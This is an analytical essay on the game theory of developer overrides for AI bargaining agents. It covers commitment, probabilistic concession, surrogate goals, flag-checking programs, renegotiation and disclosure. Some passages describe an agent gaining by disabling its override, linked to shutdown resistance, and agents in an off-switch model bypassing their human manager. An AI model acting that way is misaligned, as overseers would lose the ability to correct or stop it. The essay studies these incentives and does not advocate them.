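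The model also shows why a counterparty might limit its demand. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) extends the analysis to many rounds and stresses that an extreme demand strengthens the opponent's commitment by leaving it little to gain from conceding. In the demand game with *c* = 1, a counterparty that locks in a demand for 9.5 leaves only half a unit, which is too little to justify an override, so the counterparty gets nothing.

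The risk of conflict is greater when the players are unsure how costly it will be to back down. Vincent Crawford modelled this case in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates and extends his model. Two players announce demands without knowing what backing down will cost them. If the demands conflict, each player privately learns its own cost, which is more than the whole amount being divided with probability *q* and zero otherwise. A player with the high cost never backs down, so conflicting demands end without agreement with probability at least *q*². Dutta proves that an equilibrium with this risk exists for every *q* between 0 and 1. If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of ending without agreement.

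Even players who are rarely stuck can't avoid the risk. The reason is easiest to see in a variant where both costs become public after the demands. Suppose the players planned to make compatible demands. One of them would get half the pie or less, and could demand almost all of it instead. If its cost turns out to be zero, it can still accept what the other player was offering, so it loses nothing. If its cost turns out to be high, the other player gives way with probability 1 − *q*. When *q* is below one half, that is worth more than half the pie on average, so the player makes the larger demand and the demands are no longer compatible.

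Two developers might face a similar temptation if their overrides are unreliable, for example because each needs an emergency sign-off that sometimes doesn't arrive in time. Each may let its agent demand too much, hoping the other developer will be the one who manages to step in.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. In their model, chance determines whether each player backs down after conflicting demands. Each player's commitment holds with a fixed probability, however much the player demanded, and a player whose commitment fails has to concede. As Dutta describes the result, both players demand the entire pie. Asking for less would not make the other side more likely to give way. If each commitment holds independently with probability 0.9, both sides end up with nothing 81% of the time.

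These results suggest that a developer should care what the counterparty believes an override would cost, as well as whether it knows one exists. Consistent with this, *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) summarises the literature as finding that commitment typically changes the division without causing a breakdown if both sides know the costs and choose for themselves whether to back down. Uncertainty about costs doesn't always cause a breakdown either. Dutta finds that if costs can take any value in a range and become almost public before the players decide, disagreement disappears in some cases, including whenever both players face the same cost.

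People also exploit commitment less than these theories predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. One player proposed a division. If the talks failed, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder received nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. A purely selfish responder should have insisted on 10 euros, but most committed to about an equal split. Their paper also describes a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders chose both a minimum share and a cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when that cost was too high for the responder to back down, much as the demand game implies.

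### How the pressure reaches the developer

A version of this worry also appears in open-source game theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying the other side's commitment takes time, both may lock in before either notices the clash. Each AI could try to avoid this by demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But each might expect an opponent who sees this willingness to back down to exploit it with high demands, and so prefer an unconditional commitment.

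The remark appears in a footnote about commitments that AIs make for themselves, and describes how they might reason rather than how any system has behaved. It applies at least as well to a developer's discretionary override, which isn't limited to certain cases as an exception written by the AI could be.

A counterparty that knows about the override also knows whom to pressure. Schelling noticed this weakness in commitments that depend on a third party. In his example, a house buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to accept $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling concluded that most such contracts only change where the bargaining happens and who does it. They help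 the buyer if the third party is harder to reach than the buyer or has less reason to give way.

Arguing with an AI agent that refuses every offer below 5 is pointless, so a counterparty who knows about the override will ignore the agent and call the developer. The developer may be easier to move because it has more to lose. In Schelling's example, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one threatens to raise an unrelated tariff. The threat is useless if the other country's representatives have no authority to discuss anything except cheese and cars. Similarly, an agent that can only negotiate the price of one shipment can't respond to a threat to cancel a different contract. Its developer can, so the override lets the counterparty use the developer's other business as leverage.

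The pressure may also fall on an individual employee. Schelling observed that rotating watchmen and police officers protects them from threats and limits the bribes they can take, and the same reasoning applies to whoever holds the credentials for an override.

A developer with many agents does have one good defence, because a reputation for giving in would hurt it in other negotiations. Like a union that bargains with many employers, it can say that a concession to one would oblige it to concede to all. But Schelling pointed out that this requires publicity. If the counterparty offers to keep the concession confidential, the developer loses this defence because its reputation is no longer at stake.

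### The temptation to remove the override

The obvious remedy is to remove the power to concede. Schelling mentions bank vaults with time locks, and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm or lock. A robber gains nothing by threatening a bank manager or a driver who can't open the door.

In the demand game, removing the override raises the developer's payoff from 2 to 5. The developer has to weigh this 3-unit gain against the harm the override might have prevented. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of malfunctioning in a way that only an override could stop. Removing the override is then worthwhile if the damage would be less than 300 units. A developer sees the bad deals every day but may well underestimate that damage, particularly if much of it would fall on other people.

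The agent may have the same incentive. If its goal is to get good terms for its user, it can gain 3 units by disabling the override before the counterparty makes its demand. Soares and colleagues worried that agents would resist shutdown to protect their goals. Bargaining gives them another reason to resist, because an agent that *visibly* can't be corrected gets better offers.

The presence of other agents can undermine deference even when nobody is hostile. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) builds on a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a single agent is unsure whether an action would help or harm. The agent can act immediately, wait for a human to approve or block the action, or switch itself off. Waiting lets the agent benefit from what the human knows, so it prefers to wait if it is uncertain enough and expects the human to choose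 well enough.

The paper shows that two such agents may stop deferring when they are together. In its main example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a manager can block either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, but is quite uncertain about both. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, so the result is a weighted average of the two. The manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly.

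If the other agent has switched itself off, each agent slightly prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48). If both wait, the first expects 0.39 and the second 0.40. But the first can then expect 0.41 by launching its campaign without permission, because waiting would allow the manager to run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to do harm. If the first acts, the second expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting. Both therefore bypass the manager, and the first expects −0.10 and the second 0.10, which is worse for each than if both had waited.

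Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, agents that defer alone also defer in a group of any size. But a small departure from that sum can break this guarantee. With their standard settings, an agent defers if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 would defer alone, but if acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 when the other agent acts, so it no longer defers. The advertising example is also close to the limit, at 0.48, but the paper reports the same failure for many other ways of combining the two values.

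This is only indirect evidence about exploitation. The agents in the model answer to one human and receive the same actual payoff. They act without permission because they disagree about what would help. A hostile counterparty would have different goals, and nobody in the model makes demands or threats. Agrawal and colleagues expect settings with several principals to be even harder, but leave them to future work.

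### Conceding just rarely enough

A policy of conceding only some of the time can let a developer keep the ability to concede without making high demands profitable. If the counterparty in the demand game locks 8 and the developer concedes with probability *p*, the counterparty gets 8*p* on average. Locking 5 earns it 5 for certain, so locking 8 is worse on average if 8*p* < 5, or *p* < 62.5%.

Suppose the developer sets *p* at 60%. The counterparty then expects 4.8 from locking 8, so it does better by locking 5. If it locks 8 anyway, perhaps by mistake, the developer still gets 1.2 on average, while a developer who never concedes gets nothing. The limit on *p* falls as the demand rises, to about 56% for a demand of 9. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the same rule for splitting $10, in which a player always accepts $5, accepts $4 with probability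 just under 5/6, and accepts $3 with probability a little further under 5/7.

This policy also helps against a counterparty that would make the same demand whatever the developer did. Mikhail Samin calls such a player a "stone" in the online post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. A developer gains nothing by trying to deter a stone, and the policy at least saves some of the deals.

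A commenter on another post, *Probabilistic Negotiation*, objected that the rule gives a rational opponent no more reason to make a fair offer than a flat refusal does, and encourages an over-optimistic opponent to gamble on a low one. Both points seem right. The rule's advantage is that it saves some deals after someone has already made an unfair demand, so it is most useful where honest mistakes are common. It still loses some of those deals, because if the counterparty sincerely believes it deserves 6 units, the developer has to turn it down slightly more than one time in six.

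The more serious problem is sticking to the policy. When the random draw tells the developer to refuse, it still prefers 2 to 0, and a counterparty that expects it to ignore the draw will lock 8. The blog post justifies the rule with logical decision theory, an unorthodox account of rational choice, and notes that the theorems it relies on have not yet been proved. The arithmetic above holds without those theorems, but only if the developer can't redraw.

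Reputation could provide this. A developer that ignores the draw gains 2 now and, if word gets out, loses 3 in each later negotiation. Following the policy is worthwhile if there is at least a 40% chance of another negotiation after each one. But if the policy is to concede 60% of the time, one concession doesn't show whether the developer is following it. To tell, outsiders would need a long public record or a random draw they could check themselves.

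### Giving threats a harmless target

Probabilistic concession is meant to make exploitation unprofitable, whereas surrogate goals are meant to make threats harmless when they fail, though threats may still sometimes succeed. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), which also tests ways of giving language models such goals, explains the idea with two business rivals. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Her threat is just as likely to succeed, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

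Unlike a commitment never to give in, the surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off, so she has less reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't have to work out what a fair settlement would be. But if the agent treats both threats alike, Alice has no reason to prefer the new one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, although this could backfire if Alice ignores the surrogate goal.

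A surrogate goal would not stop the counterparty in the demand game from locking in a demand of 8, because the harm comes from losing the deal itself. It might even encourage high demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that agents may demand more if they expect conflict to be less harmful, so counterparties will cooperate with such schemes only if taking part doesn't reward higher demands.

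Overrides also cause a problem for the surrogate goal, because Alice must believe that the agent really cares about burned money. Bob doesn't care about it, so if he can override the agent, he will be tempted to order it to stand firm whenever it is about to leave the market over a harmless threat. Alice can foresee this as easily as the counterparty in the demand game foresees a concession, and will go back to threatening the advertisements. The surrogate goal protects Bob only if he is unable or unwilling to stop his agent from giving in.

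## The view that a disclosed override can support conditional cooperation

So far the counterparty has known that an override exists but not whether the developer is using it. With some overrides, the counterparty can see when they are in use. Suppose an agent's code checks a public flag before it acts, and the developer has to switch the flag on to take control. Anyone who can read the flag then knows whether the agent or the developer is in charge, and can make cooperation depend on which it is.

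Disclosure might also help without a flag. Agents make mistakes, so a counterparty may prefer to deal with one that somebody can correct. If both sides have committed to incompatible demands, the developer's power to withdraw a commitment might save the deal.

### Code that checks the override

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose player 1's developer has a discretionary override with such a flag. Player 2 submits a program that defects if the flag is on. If the flag is off, the program cooperates as long as it can prove that player 1's agent cooperates *whenever the flag is off*. Player 1's agent, left alone, applies the same test to player 2's program. (This construction is an illustration that applies the earlier results by inference.)

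An ordinary FairBot does not cooperate with an overridable agent, but the new program needs a proof only for the case in which the developer does not intervene. Löb's theorem provides that proof, as it did for two FairBots, with *p* now standing for "if the flag is off, both programs cooperate".

The developer gets 3 by leaving the agent alone. If it switches the flag on, player 2's program defects, and the developer can get at most 1. The developer therefore loses at least 2 units by using the override, which gained it 2 when nobody could see it in use, and this requires no contract or court. The developer still has the override for emergencies, and will use it if the agent is about to do something that would leave the developer with less than 1. The theorem on undetectable deviations no longer applies, because switching the flag on changes what player 2's program reads.

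This works only if the flag stays visible until player 2 can no longer respond, and the developer can't intervene after that. Suppose player 2's program reads the flag at noon and its cooperation is then final, but the developer can intervene until 12:01. The developer waits until after noon and collects 5, even though the flag was accurate the whole time. *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions code that someone can modify after inspection as a difficulty for program equilibrium in general.

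A developer who can't time the intervention precisely risks having the flag noticed. If the flag goes unnoticed with probability *h*, the developer expects 5*h* + (1 − *h*), or 1 + 4*h*, from using the override. That is less than 3 as long as *h* is below one half. But developers can usually choose when to intervene, so a gap of even a few milliseconds could be enough.

If both developers have overrides, both must lose the power to intervene at the same time, since otherwise the one who can act last will wait. Another option is to split the deal into small stages and check the flag before each. With ten equal stages, a developer who overrides its agent undetected gains 0.2 instead of 2 before player 2's program stops cooperating. The developer is then deterred if overriding reduces its payoff by just over 0.2. If overriding doesn't reduce its payoff, cooperation still fails, because the developer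 would override in the last stage, so player 2 would defect there, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage.

The counterparty's program doesn't have to end the relationship the first time the flag goes on. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) studies games in which players can revise their planned actions as play goes on. Earlier strategies for these games never forgave a deviation, but the paper constructs equilibria with limited punishment, so players can return to cooperation even after an accidental deviation. The model has no override, but a program that reads a flag could follow the same pattern, suspending cooperation while a developer carries out repairs and resuming it afterwards.

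The flag also has to be accurate. A developer with a host-level override can replace the whole program and leave the flag off, so the flag needs to be somewhere the developer doesn't control. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of AI agents through smart contracts, comes close to this. Its override protocol can freeze an agent, and another contract could then check the agent's status before paying or delivering. The protocol also logs each use of the override with a justification. This log would help a counterparty claim damages later, but the counterparty's program would need to check the status to stop in time. Neither the status nor the log would reveal that someone had retrained the model behind the agent.

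A visible override flag protects an agent's promises but not its refusals. In the demand game, the counterparty wants the developer to step in and concede, so it has no reason to write code that punishes the developer for doing so. A developer might therefore prefer to show the flag only to counterparties whose code responds to it in the right way.

### When the counterparty wants a correctable agent

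The counterparty also has reason to worry about an agent that nobody can stop. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that player 1's agent usually cooperates, but in 5% of cases it develops a fault that causes harm, such as shipping a dangerous product or leaking the counterparty's data, and leaves the counterparty with −20. An override lets the developer catch four in five of these faults and cancel the deal, which gives the counterparty the no-deal payoff of 1.

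| What happens | How often | Counterparty's payoff without an override | Counterparty's payoff with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 95% | 3 | 3 |
| Fault the developer could catch | 4% | −20 | 1 |
| Fault the developer would miss | 1% | −20 | −20 |
| Average | | 1.85 | 2.69 |

The override raises the counterparty's average payoff by 0.84 if the developer uses it only for faults. The developer might also misuse it by forcing a defection when nothing is wrong, which would lower the counterparty's payoff by 3. Since 95% of cases are fault-free, misuse in a fraction *m* of them lowers the average payoff by 2.85*m*. The counterparty is better off with the override as long as *m* is below 0.84/2.85, or about 29%.

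That tolerance depends heavily on the agent's fault rate. At 1%, the counterparty would accept misuse in only about 6% of the fault-free cases. At 10%, it would expect 2.38 from an agent with an override and 0.7 from an agent without one, which is less than it gets by refusing to deal. It would therefore refuse if the developer did not disclose the override.

The 29% is better read as how much doubt about the developer's honesty the counterparty can tolerate, not as evidence that the developer will keep misuse below that level. A purely self-interested developer with a free override will still misuse it every time, leaving the counterparty with an average of −0.16. An override that can only cancel the deal is much easier to accept. The counterparty then loses 2 instead of 3 from misuse, so its tolerance rises to about 44%. The developer also has little reason to misuse the override, since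 cancelling a good deal gives it 1 instead of 3.

The developer also has to want to stop the fault. An agent that sends every invoice twice, for example, makes the developer money at the counterparty's expense. If the counterparty's code also checks a flag, the developer gets a payoff of 1 by stepping in, so it will step in only when the fault would leave it with less than 1. The counterparty can therefore rely on the override for faults that hurt both sides, but should look for other protection against those that profit the developer.

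This argument rests on arithmetic, without a published model behind it. The case for taking back commitments has a larger literature.

### Programs that renegotiate

Two sides can lock themselves into a bad outcome even if each can read the other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

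| | Assistant 2 picks slot 1 | Assistant 2 picks slot 2 | Assistant 2 picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant 1 picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant 1 picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each principal may expect the other to submit a program that asks for the slot its principal prefers but gives way to an opponent whose code always insists on its own slot. The best reply to such a program is to always insist. If both principals reason this way, both assistants insist and the meeting doesn't happen.

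A *renegotiation program* is a wrapper around whatever program the player would otherwise have submitted, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call the default. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. It compares the improvement on that outcome that it would accept with the one that the other program would accept.
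4. If the two are the same, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

In the meeting example, both programs might switch to slot 3 whenever their choices would clash, so each principal gets 1 instead of 0. This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the players behave that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would have done originally. The surrogate goals described above are a special case. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of safe Pareto improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022).

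DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by adding the renegotiation wrapper, provided the player is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so, for example because agreeing to renegotiate looks weak. If the two programs accept the same improvement, the player gains. If they don't, the other program treats the wrapped program exactly as it would have treated the default.

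The players still have to agree on the same improvement, which could revive the original conflict. In a more elaborate version, each program specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and the two programs select an efficient outcome that is in both sets. The paper argues that this guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. That payoff, which is 1 in the meeting example, is roughly what a player would get by giving in completely, so the guarantee is valuable when conflict is worse than surrender, as in many wars. It adds nothing in the demand game, where a failed deal and total surrender both give a payoff of 0.

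That guarantee is now in some doubt. A plain-language version of the paper, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, opens with a correction prompted by the researcher Lukas Finnveden. The proof relied on the assumption that the other side has no reason to bargain harder against a program that offers this minimum. But a player who can fall back on the minimum has less to lose by bargaining hard. The proposed repair is to offer the minimum only to programs that don't take advantage of it, but as of April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk had not yet confirmed that this works. The correction doesn't affect the basic four-step program, although the Center also questions the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiators.

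A one-sided developer override doesn't meet the conditions of these proofs, which require that both players submit their programs at the same time, that nobody changes them afterwards, and that both programs contain the renegotiation step. Suppose assistant 1 insists on slot 1, assistant 2 insists on slot 2, and only assistant 1's developer can intervene. That developer can only accept slot 2, because it cannot move the meeting to slot 3 alone.

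The meeting still takes place, and the developer gets 1, as under renegotiation, but the counterparty gets 3 instead of 1. A counterparty that expects renegotiation has some reason to avoid a clash, because a clash will earn it only 1. If it knows about the override, it can insist on slot 2 every time. It therefore treats an agent with an override differently from the same agent without one, which the no-punishment assumption rules out.

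### Contracts that both firms can reopen

Renegotiation can also support cooperation by making cheating pointless. Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, studies two firms that sell the same product. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The owners leave this decision to managers, who know the size of the market, and pay them according to a mix of profit and revenue.

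If the contracts are public and nobody can change them, each owner puts extra weight on revenue to push the rival into producing less. But both owners do it, so both firms produce too much and earn less than they would without managers. Merzoni then allows one round of renegotiation before production and shows that the owners can do as well as a cartel. The figures below apply the formulas to a market where the first unit would earn a margin of 10 and each further unit lowers the price by 1.

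| | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Owners choose output themselves | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| Managers with fixed public contracts | 4 | 8 |
| Managers with public contracts open to renegotiation, at best | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The owners start with contracts that lead to an output of 2.5 each, and pay each manager just enough to stay. If owner 1 instead signs a contract that encourages higher output, the price will fall and manager 2's expected pay will drop below what it takes to keep him. Because the contracts are public, manager 2 foresees this and threatens to quit unless his owner renegotiates. In the model this reopens both contracts, and the owners end up with the aggressive ones that earn them 8 each. Deviating therefore lowers owner 1's profit from 12.5 to 8. The same threat supports every symmetric outcome with profits between 8 and 12.5, and Merzoni suggests that the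 owners would naturally settle on the best one.

Merzoni's argument requires the final contracts to be common knowledge before the managers act, which rules out secret rewriting. Merzoni suggests that firms could ensure this by requiring shareholders to ratify contracts or by depositing them in public records. A public register of agents' code might work similarly.

A developer override fits the model only if the counterparty sees the rewritten agent and can rewrite its own agent before either acts. A discretionary override guarantees neither condition. Someone must also call for renegotiation. Merzoni's managers do this because they can leave a contract that no longer pays enough. An AI agent normally can't resign, so its code would need an explicit rule that reopens the deal when the other side's code changes.

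The cooperation in this model is also collusion at the expense of customers, who pay more and get less. Merzoni notes that the contracts would be hard to recognise as anticompetitive, since they simply reward managers for profit, and recommends that antitrust authorities look at delegation more closely. AI agents with contracts like these would be better for the two firms than for the public.

### Commitments with a cooling-off period

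A proposal called *Boomerang*, which appeared as an online post, addresses commitment races, in which each side hurries to lock in a demand before the other does. It makes every commitment revocable for a fixed period. The main rules are:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and nobody can shorten the delay.
2. During the delay, each party decides whether to keep or withdraw its commitment, and submits the decision in sealed form. It reveals the decision only after the delay ends. Anyone who learns it earlier gains the power to cancel the commitment, which discourages parties from leaking it.
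3. A party can make its decision depend on another party's decision only if its own commitment becomes binding later.

The post illustrates this with a game of chicken between two drivers, Alice and Bob. If both dare, each gets −100. If only one dares, that driver gets 10 and the one who swerves gets −20. Alice commits to daring one second into the game. Bob makes the same commitment a second later, before he hears of hers. Without the protocol, they would crash.

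A one-minute delay gives Bob time to find out that he committed second. He submits a sealed decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers. Alice keeps hers, which becomes binding first, so Bob swerves.

A fourth rule allows bargaining by letting an earlier commitment depend on a later one, if both parties agree. Bob can then offer to stop his car if Alice stops hers, to admit publicly that she is the braver driver, and to pay her 1. Alice gets 11 instead of 10, and Bob gets −1 instead of −20.

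The protocol needs a central system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that can establish when each party committed. Parties must also find it unattractive to commit anywhere else, which is a harder requirement to meet. A commenter objected that Alice would use an irrevocable commitment outside the system, and that a promise she can take back isn't a commitment. The reply was that Alice loses nothing by waiting, because her commitment still becomes binding before Bob's. That seems right for a driver who knows she is first, but less so for one who fears she might be second. According to the post itself, a party could also cheat by announcing its decision and paying a reliable proxy to seal it.

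In *Multilateral bargaining with concession costs*, Caruana, Einav and Quint analyse a more gradual version of the same idea. Their players can change their demands as often as they like before a deadline, but each change costs more as the deadline approaches. If the cost of a developer override rose in the same way, the developer could change the agent's position at little cost while the parties were still exploring, but by the end that position would be close to a commitment.

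A discretionary override is more like a cooling-off period that never ends. The counterparty's commitment becomes binding at some point, but the developer can always withdraw its own. This leaves the developer permanently in Bob's position, as the one who can still swerve. That is a disadvantage because, as the post observes, being unable to react to the other side is a privilege. An override that expired at a fixed time known to both sides would fit the protocol.

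### Revision by rule and revision at will

The main objection to using these results to defend overrides is that they all rely on revision that both sides have agreed to or that follows fixed rules, and a discretionary override meets neither condition. In the newest work on safe Pareto improvements, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explicitly assume that the players can make joint, binding commitments before the game starts.

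Their main example is another game of chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would normally never do this, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff.

The players agree to write their moves on paper first and to be bound by a fixed rule that turns the written moves into real actions. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3 units, so they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, so each gets −2 on average instead of −9. The rule moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and neither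 can end up worse off than in the original game.

If player 1's developer has a discretionary override, it can wait until player 2 has conceded, then block the payment and keep all 8 units, leaving player 2 with nothing. Player 2 could get 1 unit by swerving in the original game, so it won't sign the agreement if it expects the developer to do this. The override then prevents an agreement that would have helped both sides.

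Overrides can be subject to rules too. Under *AgentCity*'s protocol, the person or agent that freezes another agent must be a registered adjudicator, have no stake in the job, and not have used up a quota for that kind of intervention. A counterparty could reasonably accept an override with these limits, but it would no longer be the developer's override.

The objection is weaker against code that checks a flag, because player 2 can write such code without anyone's agreement. But the developer must still lose the power to intervene once player 2's move is final. A developer that announces only that it may intervene at any time, for any reason, gives the counterparty no condition on which to cooperate.

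## Whether keeping quiet about an override protects anyone

A developer who expects to be worse off after disclosing an override can keep quiet about it. Keeping quiet helps only if disclosure would have changed what the counterparty does, which depends on the probability π that the counterparty already assigns to an override.

### What silence is worth

The demand game and the Prisoner's Dilemma show where this belief starts to matter. The illustrative calculations below assume that the developer cares only about its own payoff and that using any override does not itself reduce that payoff.

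In the demand game, a counterparty that locks in a demand for 5 of the 10 units gets 5 for certain. If it locks in a demand for 8, it gets 8 when the developer can override the agent's refusal and nothing when nobody can. Its average payoff from demanding 8 is therefore 8π, where π is the probability that the developer can override the refusal. It demands 8 if 8π > 5, or π > 62.5%.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer with a free override will always use it, so the calculation is the same as for an override that fires by accident, with π in place of *q*. The counterparty therefore cooperates if 3(1 − π) ≥ 1, or π ≤ 2/3.

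The table shows what happens when a developer reveals whether it has an override instead of keeping quiet. A developer without one does this by proving that it has none.

| | Counterparty thought an override unlikely (π below the threshold) | Counterparty thought an override likely (π above the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand game, override exists | Developer falls from 5 to 2, counterparty rises from 5 to 8 | No change (2 and 8) |
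| Demand game, no override | No change (5 each) | Both rise from 0 to 5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, override exists | Developer falls from 5 to 1, counterparty rises from 0 to 1 | No change (1 each) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, no override | No change (3 each) | Both rise from 1 to 3 |

So silence protects a developer only if it has an override and the counterparty doubts that it does. Silence then lets the developer keep an even split it would otherwise lose in the demand game, and the chance to cheat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even an honest developer has a reason to stay quiet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it gets 3 if the counterparty suspects nothing but only 1 if the counterparty hears about the override and doesn't trust the developer.

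Above the thresholds, the developer without an override is the one who suffers. In the demand game, the counterparty commits to demanding 8, the agent refuses because nobody can override it, and both sides get nothing.

The 62.5% threshold also slightly overstates how much silence protects, because it assumes that 8 is the only high demand available. A counterparty that can lock any amount would demand almost all 10 units once π rose just above one half.

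### Silence as an admission

Silence is evidence, so it may change what the counterparty believes. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can say as little as it likes but can't lie, because anyone can open the box afterwards and check.

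If the seller of a box of apples says it holds "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. Buyers always assume the worst consistent with what the seller has told them, so the seller does best to tell them everything. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman chose a case that favours concealment, with a single seller who will never meet the buyers again.

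Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer's strategy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything. This holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect when the salesman withholds something.

Applied to overrides, the argument is that developers without one will prove it, so the counterparty will assume that any developer who stays silent has one. This application is an inference, since neither paper concerns AI agents. Whether developers without an override have a reason to prove it depends on the thresholds above. In the demand game, if π is above 62.5%, each of these developers gets nothing by staying silent and 5 by proving it has no override, so all of them will prove it.

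Below the threshold, these developers already get 5, so they gain nothing from proof and everyone can stay silent. But this silence is fragile. Suppose 50 out of 100 developers have an override, so π starts at 50% and counterparties lock 5. If more than 20 of the other 50 publish proof that they have none, perhaps to please a regulator or an insurer, then more than 62.5% of the developers who are still silent have overrides. Counterparties then start to lock 8 against the silent developers, and the remaining ones without overrides have to publish too.

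Unravelling can continue even when developers have to pay for proof. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper on what company managers tell investors, points out that disclosure costs stop it only if they outweigh the benefits of disclosing. Above the thresholds, proof is worth 5 units to a developer without an override in the demand game, but only 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An audit that cost 3 units per deal would therefore be worth buying in the demand game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

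### Proving that there is no override

A developer without an override has to prove that something is absent, which is much harder than proving that something is present. The counterparty can read the agent's code and see that no branch takes instructions from the developer, but that doesn't rule out an override through the host that runs the agent.

This breaks the argument at its first step, because developers without overrides who can't prove they have none stay silent like everyone else. Counterparties then can't infer anything from silence, so they have to judge by how common overrides are. Overrides are probably common, since any developer who controls the servers has a host-level override. Counterparties who understand this will act as if there is an override, and the few developers who have none will lose deals.

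An outside auditor could supply some of the missing evidence, but the developer would usually choose the auditor. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who begins uninformed and privately chooses which experiments to run. Such a sender can mislead through both the experiments it chooses and what it reveals. Similarly, a developer could commission an audit that covers the code but not the servers, or commission five audits and publish the best one. A counterparty would want to know which audits took place, and ideally to choose them.

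It is easy, by contrast, to prove that an override exists, because the developer can halt the agent while the counterparty watches. The developer will want to do this if the counterparty prefers an agent that somebody can correct, as in the earlier example of the agent with a 10% fault rate. Grossman's argument then applies in reverse. Developers who can stop their agents show that they can, and counterparties start to suspect that a silent developer can't.

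### Keeping the price of an override vague

A developer can disclose that an override exists without saying what it would cost to use. This matters because knowing the cost is more useful to the counterparty in the demand game than knowing that the override exists.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, explain why unravelling can fail even when the sender could prove everything for free. If a buyer reveals exactly what a product is worth to her, the seller will charge that amount, and she will gain nothing from the purchase. The usual argument for unravelling assumes that every group of silent senders includes someone who would strictly prefer to be known for what they are, but no buyer here would.

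Their theorem makes three assumptions. First, the sender never strictly gains by revealing her type completely. Second, for each message there is a worst-case type, and no type that could have sent the message would rather be treated as that type than as itself. Third, the sender's type is drawn from a continuous range, and the receiver's choices satisfy a continuity condition. Ali and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, voluntary disclosure has equilibria with average payoffs arbitrarily close to those of any rule that someone could commit to in advance about what the receiver will learn. Such rules include complete silence, full revelation and many kinds of partial disclosure.

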